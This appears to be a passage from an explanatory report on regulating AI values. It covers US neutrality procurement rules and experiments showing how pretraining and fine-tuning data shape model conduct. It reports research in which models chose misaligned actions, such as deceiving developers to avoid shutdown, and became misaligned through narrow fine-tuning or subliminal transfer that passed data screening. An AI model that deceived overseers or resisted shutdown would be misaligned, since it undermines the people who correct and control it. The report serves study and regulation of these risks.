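No technique has all five qualities, and some cannot be combined. A model cannot give everyone the same answer and also match each user's leaning, unless all its users lean the same way. A model that tries to avoid taking a side by stating only a fact can still seem to take one. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a model that replies with the current share may seem to endorse it.

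Presenting every reasonable view seems closest to what the executive order calls for, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model that gives a weak view equal space can mislead people about that view's credibility. They also note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer that insisted on using sources from each side equally might have to include worse ones, which would bring the order's two principles into conflict.

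### How far the fairness theorems carry over

The dispute resembles the one over COMPAS: several sensible measures can produce different results for the same system, so whoever picks the measure largely decides the outcome. For factual claims, it is the same conflict between accuracy and demographic parity, with parties in place of racial groups. Suppose politicians from parties X and Y each make 50 checkable claims, and 30 of X's and 20 of Y's are true. A perfectly accurate model will confirm 60% of X's claims and 40% of Y's. To confirm the same number from each party, it would have to make at least ten mistakes.

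Chouldechova's formula also applies if the model sometimes errs. The base rate is then the share of claims that are true, and a confirmation counts as a flag.

| | Party X | Party Y |
|---|---|---|
| True claims confirmed | 27 of 30 | 18 of 20 |
| False claims confirmed | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| True, among those confirmed | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The model confirms the same share of true claims from both parties, and a claim it confirms is equally likely to be true whichever party made it. But it wrongly confirms false claims from X more than twice as often as false claims from Y. Politicians from Y could call that bias, while politicians from X could cite the other two rows as evidence of neutrality.

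The formula does not apply to questions of value. Whether taxes should rise, for example, has no recorded outcome, so there is no base rate or false positive. The three methods of measuring slant also use different material, such as essays, questionnaire answers and people's ratings, and no equation links their results. A model could in principle pass all three on a given set of questions. Fisher and colleagues write some of their definitions in mathematical notation, but they argue for impossibility on philosophical and practical grounds. Nobody appears to have proved an equivalent theorem for political neutrality as a whole.

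### The case for the rules and the case against

Supporters of the rules can argue that taxpayers of every party pay for the software the government buys, and that a person who asks an agency's chatbot about benefits or the law is unlikely to notice a hidden slant. Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which biased models shifted people's political opinions. Governments already require civil servants to try to be impartial, though none can be perfectly so, and the same reasoning supports requiring neutrality in language models even though perfect neutrality may be impossible. The rules also intrude less than a law on training data would, because vendors can choose their own methods, keep their weights secret and correct a violation before they lose a contract.

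Critics answer that nobody knows what counts as a violation. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that GSA's retreat shows "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but fears that officials could label whatever they dislike "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

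The executive order's wording supports these fears, since it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Whether people have unconscious biases, and how much these affect their decisions, are partly questions for psychologists. Classing the concept as ideology in advance is hard to reconcile with the order's demand for scientific inquiry. M-26-04 and GSA's final clause are more even-handed because they name no ideology, but the order remains in force.

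Secret benchmarks make the vagueness worse, although some secrecy makes sense because a vendor that knew the questions could train its model to answer those well and change nothing else. The government could prevent this by keeping the questions private, and still publish its method and scoring rules. The June draft would have let contractors see the benchmarks only after the government had relied on them to take action against a contractor.

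The order disclaims any intent to regulate the private market, but its rules may also affect people who never use a government chatbot. Maintaining a separate model for federal agencies is expensive, so if the government is a large enough customer, a vendor that retrains its model to satisfy an official may sell the same version to everyone.

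## Experiments: does choosing the training data set a language model's values?

China's standard regulates the text used to train a language model, while the US purchasing rules mostly concern the model's answers. A rule about training text can control a model's behavior only if the text determines that behavior. Researchers can test whether it does by training otherwise identical models on different data.

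Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. A rule that covers one stage can miss the other. For example, a check of the developer's pretraining text would not cover the files that another company uses to fine-tune the model after downloading it.

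### Adding text to teach values

Fine-tuning can change the values a model expresses with very little text. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose positions on eight sensitive topics and prepared 80 questions with answers that fitted them. For example, a hired writer answered "What makes a person beautiful?" by explaining that standards of beauty differ between people and cultures. The answers came to at most 27,000 words in total. Solaiman and Dennison, who then worked at OpenAI, used them to fine-tune versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (weights).

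Raters who did not know which model had produced an answer found the fine-tuned models closer to the chosen positions, and the effect grew with model size. On most standard tests, the largest model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's. But fine-tuning replaced some old biases with new ones. The largest model's top word for describing Muslims changed from "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, to "Heterosexual". Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that they chose their positions from a US viewpoint. A government with quite different values could use the same method.

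Pretraining text matters too. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about dangerous AI makes models behave worse. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on roughly 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which cut about 9% of it. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

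They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In each scenario, one action was "misaligned", meaning that it went against what the developers wanted. For example, the model could deceive them to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were split into two sets, and the added documents covered the situations in the first set but not the second.

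| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked on situations that the added documents had not covered. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the added documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the model trained on filtered text had hardly seen an AI face such a choice. The 45% for ordinary text may partly reflect guessing, since a model that picked at random would score 50%.

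The effect survived later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The added text lowered scores on standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as spreading them throughout, although *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found advantages in starting early. A regulator who approved a dataset before training ended could miss a late addition that considerably changed the model's conduct.

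That addition can also be small. The text that Tice and colleagues added made up 1% of the total, while China's manual check allows 4% of sampled items to fail. In their experiment, though, only the good examples had a large effect. Their models were also far smaller than leading ones, and were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

### Narrow training that changes general conduct

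The good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes how a model behaves in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make money or argued for eradicating humanity.

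*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. The researchers traced it to patterns of activity inside the model that they call personas. Pretraining text contains many characters, including cruel and sarcastic ones, and the model learns to imitate them. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. Artificially strengthening a "toxic persona" pattern in the normal GPT-4o made it give harmful answers, and weakening the pattern in misaligned models made harmful answers rarer.

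*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise found that the relevant patterns exist in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. A fine-tuning dataset's effect therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned, so a dataset that is harmless in one model could be harmful in another.

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples. A model trained on health advice became misaligned when 25% of the advice was wrong, but a model trained on code did so only when 75% of the code was bad. When only 5% of the examples were bad, tests of the model's answers showed no misalignment, although the toxic persona was already more active. In this study, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate the misalignment.

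In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards some of them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, it too became misaligned. A check of the training examples would have missed this problem because the dataset contained only questions.

Later work disagrees about how common emergent misalignment is. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that earlier researchers had used to induce it. They scored each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible conduct). Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, and the two newest models scored lowest. The lowest score may be misleading, because the fine-tuning method could not alter some parts of that model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to apparently trivial properties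 of the data. For example, a quick recovery from misalignment depended largely on the length of the answers in the training examples.

The format of the data also seems to matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers based on the same documents did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used chemistry questions from an online forum, with answers written by people. The answers with the most downvotes made models misaligned, but so, to a lesser degree, did the answers with the most upvotes. A regulator who judged the forum data by the quality of each answer would have rejected the downvoted answers and accepted the upvoted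 ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Data can also change a model without containing anything relevant to the change. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any output that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students trained this way chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

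*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the original finding required the teacher and student to share a base model. The usual explanation is that two such models start with the same internal parameters. Giving the teacher a preference for owls shifts its parameters slightly, which also affects the numbers it writes. Training the student to imitate those numbers tends to shift its parameters in the same direction, towards a preference for owls.

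More recent experiments have relaxed this condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, worked mainly with very small models and preferences for animals. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and these students' median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting parameters and in the order of their pretraining text, only 19% of students exceeded the whole comparison group, and their median gain was 0.8 points. A little transfer occurred even between different model families, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between two other families, OLMo and Qwen. Transfer therefore does not strictly require closely related models, but large effects seem to. Developers who fine-tune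 a model on its own output meet that condition automatically.

Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can also pass a preference from one model to another. Their teacher model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love dolphins, paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than those trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gain was 18 points even when every sentence criticised dolphins, although a reviewer who read those sentences would have expected the opposite effect. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

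Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the phenomenon fragile. In their experiments, it usually vanished if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they updated all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and needs less computing power. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all parameters updated, so the title of Nief's paper overstates the finding. Still, the sensitivity to instructions is a good reason to doubt that the effect would be as strong in everyday products.

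In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data come from and testing the model that generated them. For the owl numbers, this would work better than reading the data, because questioning the teacher model would soon reveal its favourite animal.

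### The costs and benefits of filtering toxic text

Most developers filter insults, slurs and pornography out of pretraining text. This makes the pretrained model less offensive, but it can also make the model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about one billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These are the average toxicity scores on one test, where 100 is the worst:

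| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39 | 38 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36 | 16 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after correction. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which the corrections could target. The benefit varied greatly with the correction method and was very small with ordinary fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity rose again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data. The right proportion could be quite different for a much larger model.

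Tice and colleagues similarly found that the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model after pretraining, but fewer after fine-tuning. A limit on harmful pretraining text could therefore make some finished models worse, even though it improves them before fine-tuning.

Filters also remove text that few people would call harmful. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from the web. One, a list of sexual words that developers used to clean a well-known dataset, matches words regardless of context. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, this list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning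 people who are not transgender. The filters also missed nearly 3,000 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning to a group.

Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they reviewed. Both were linguistics students, and the sample was designed to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure does not show how often filters are wrong across the web. But it does suggest that filtering can make a dataset cleaner but less representative. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports a similar loss for African American Language, a group of dialects that filters remove disproportionately. These dialects make up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

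### Bias that direct questions miss

A model can reject prejudice when asked about it and still act on it elsewhere. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted a method from psychology to test for this implicit bias. The tester gives the model two names, such as John and Sara, and asks it to match each word in a list with one of them. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives "professional", "baby" and "kitchen" as examples of these words. Most models that passed explicit tests of bias still matched names and words according to racial or gender stereotypes.

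These associations probably come from ordinary text. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which much simpler programs that only recorded which words tend to appear together reproduced biases that psychologists find in people. Text can produce these biases even if every sentence is harmless on its own, as in the example from the section on China's standard, where engineers were always "he".

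A model that associates the name Sara with "kitchen" might still assess Sara's job application fairly. The evidence on dialect is more worrying because it concerns decisions. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), researchers had models make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs, criminal convictions and death sentences for speakers of African American English. Yet the same models' descriptions of African Americans were much more positive when the text mentioned race openly. Training on human feedback did not remove the dialect prejudice, and could widen the gap between it and the models' descriptions of African Americans.

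*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reported that many models still had hidden biases in early 2026 and that letting a model reason before it answers reduces some of them. The leading companies have since released newer models, which may do better. Checking this would require tests with dialects and indirect questions, because even the older models gave good answers to direct questions about race.

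### What a regulator learns from each kind of test

Checking training data can reveal a problem before it affects a model's answers. When 5% of the health advice in the OpenAI experiment was wrong, tests of the model's answers found nothing. But a random sample of 100 training examples would have included at least one piece of wrong advice more than 99% of the time, and a doctor could have recognised it. The regulator would also know what the developer had to fix. But a reviewer checking data this way would have approved the owl numbers and the questions in the reinforcement learning experiment, and could not have predicted that some 4chan text would make a model easier to correct.

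Testing a model's outputs measures its conduct directly, whichever stage of training caused it. But a tester finds only what the questions bring out. Domingues and colleagues asked models trained on insecure code the eight questions that researchers usually use to test for emergent misalignment, and found no misaligned answers. Their broader test showed that discrimination had risen 18% of the way from its original level to its maximum. A short test can also miss rare behaviour, just as a sample of training text can miss rare content. And a developer that knows the questions can fine-tune the model to answer those well, as it could with a test of political slant.

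A regulator who both inspects the training data and tests the model can compare the results. If the data look clean but the model behaves badly, the cause may be a teacher model, a reward or something the model learned before the developer obtained it. If the data contain a lot of prejudice but the answers look fair, later training may have hidden the prejudice without removing it, so the regulator should test the model with less direct questions. Neither result proves that particular text caused particular conduct. Proving that requires training a second model without the text, and each of the models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. A research group can do this with a small model, but few regulators could repeat it for a leading one.

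Inspecting the model may eventually fill part of the gap. Wang and colleagues could see the toxic persona becoming more active while the answers still looked normal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies hidden preferences from how fine-tuning changed a student model's parameters, without access to the training data. Both methods require access to a model's internals, and the US budget office tells agencies to avoid demanding such access where practicable.
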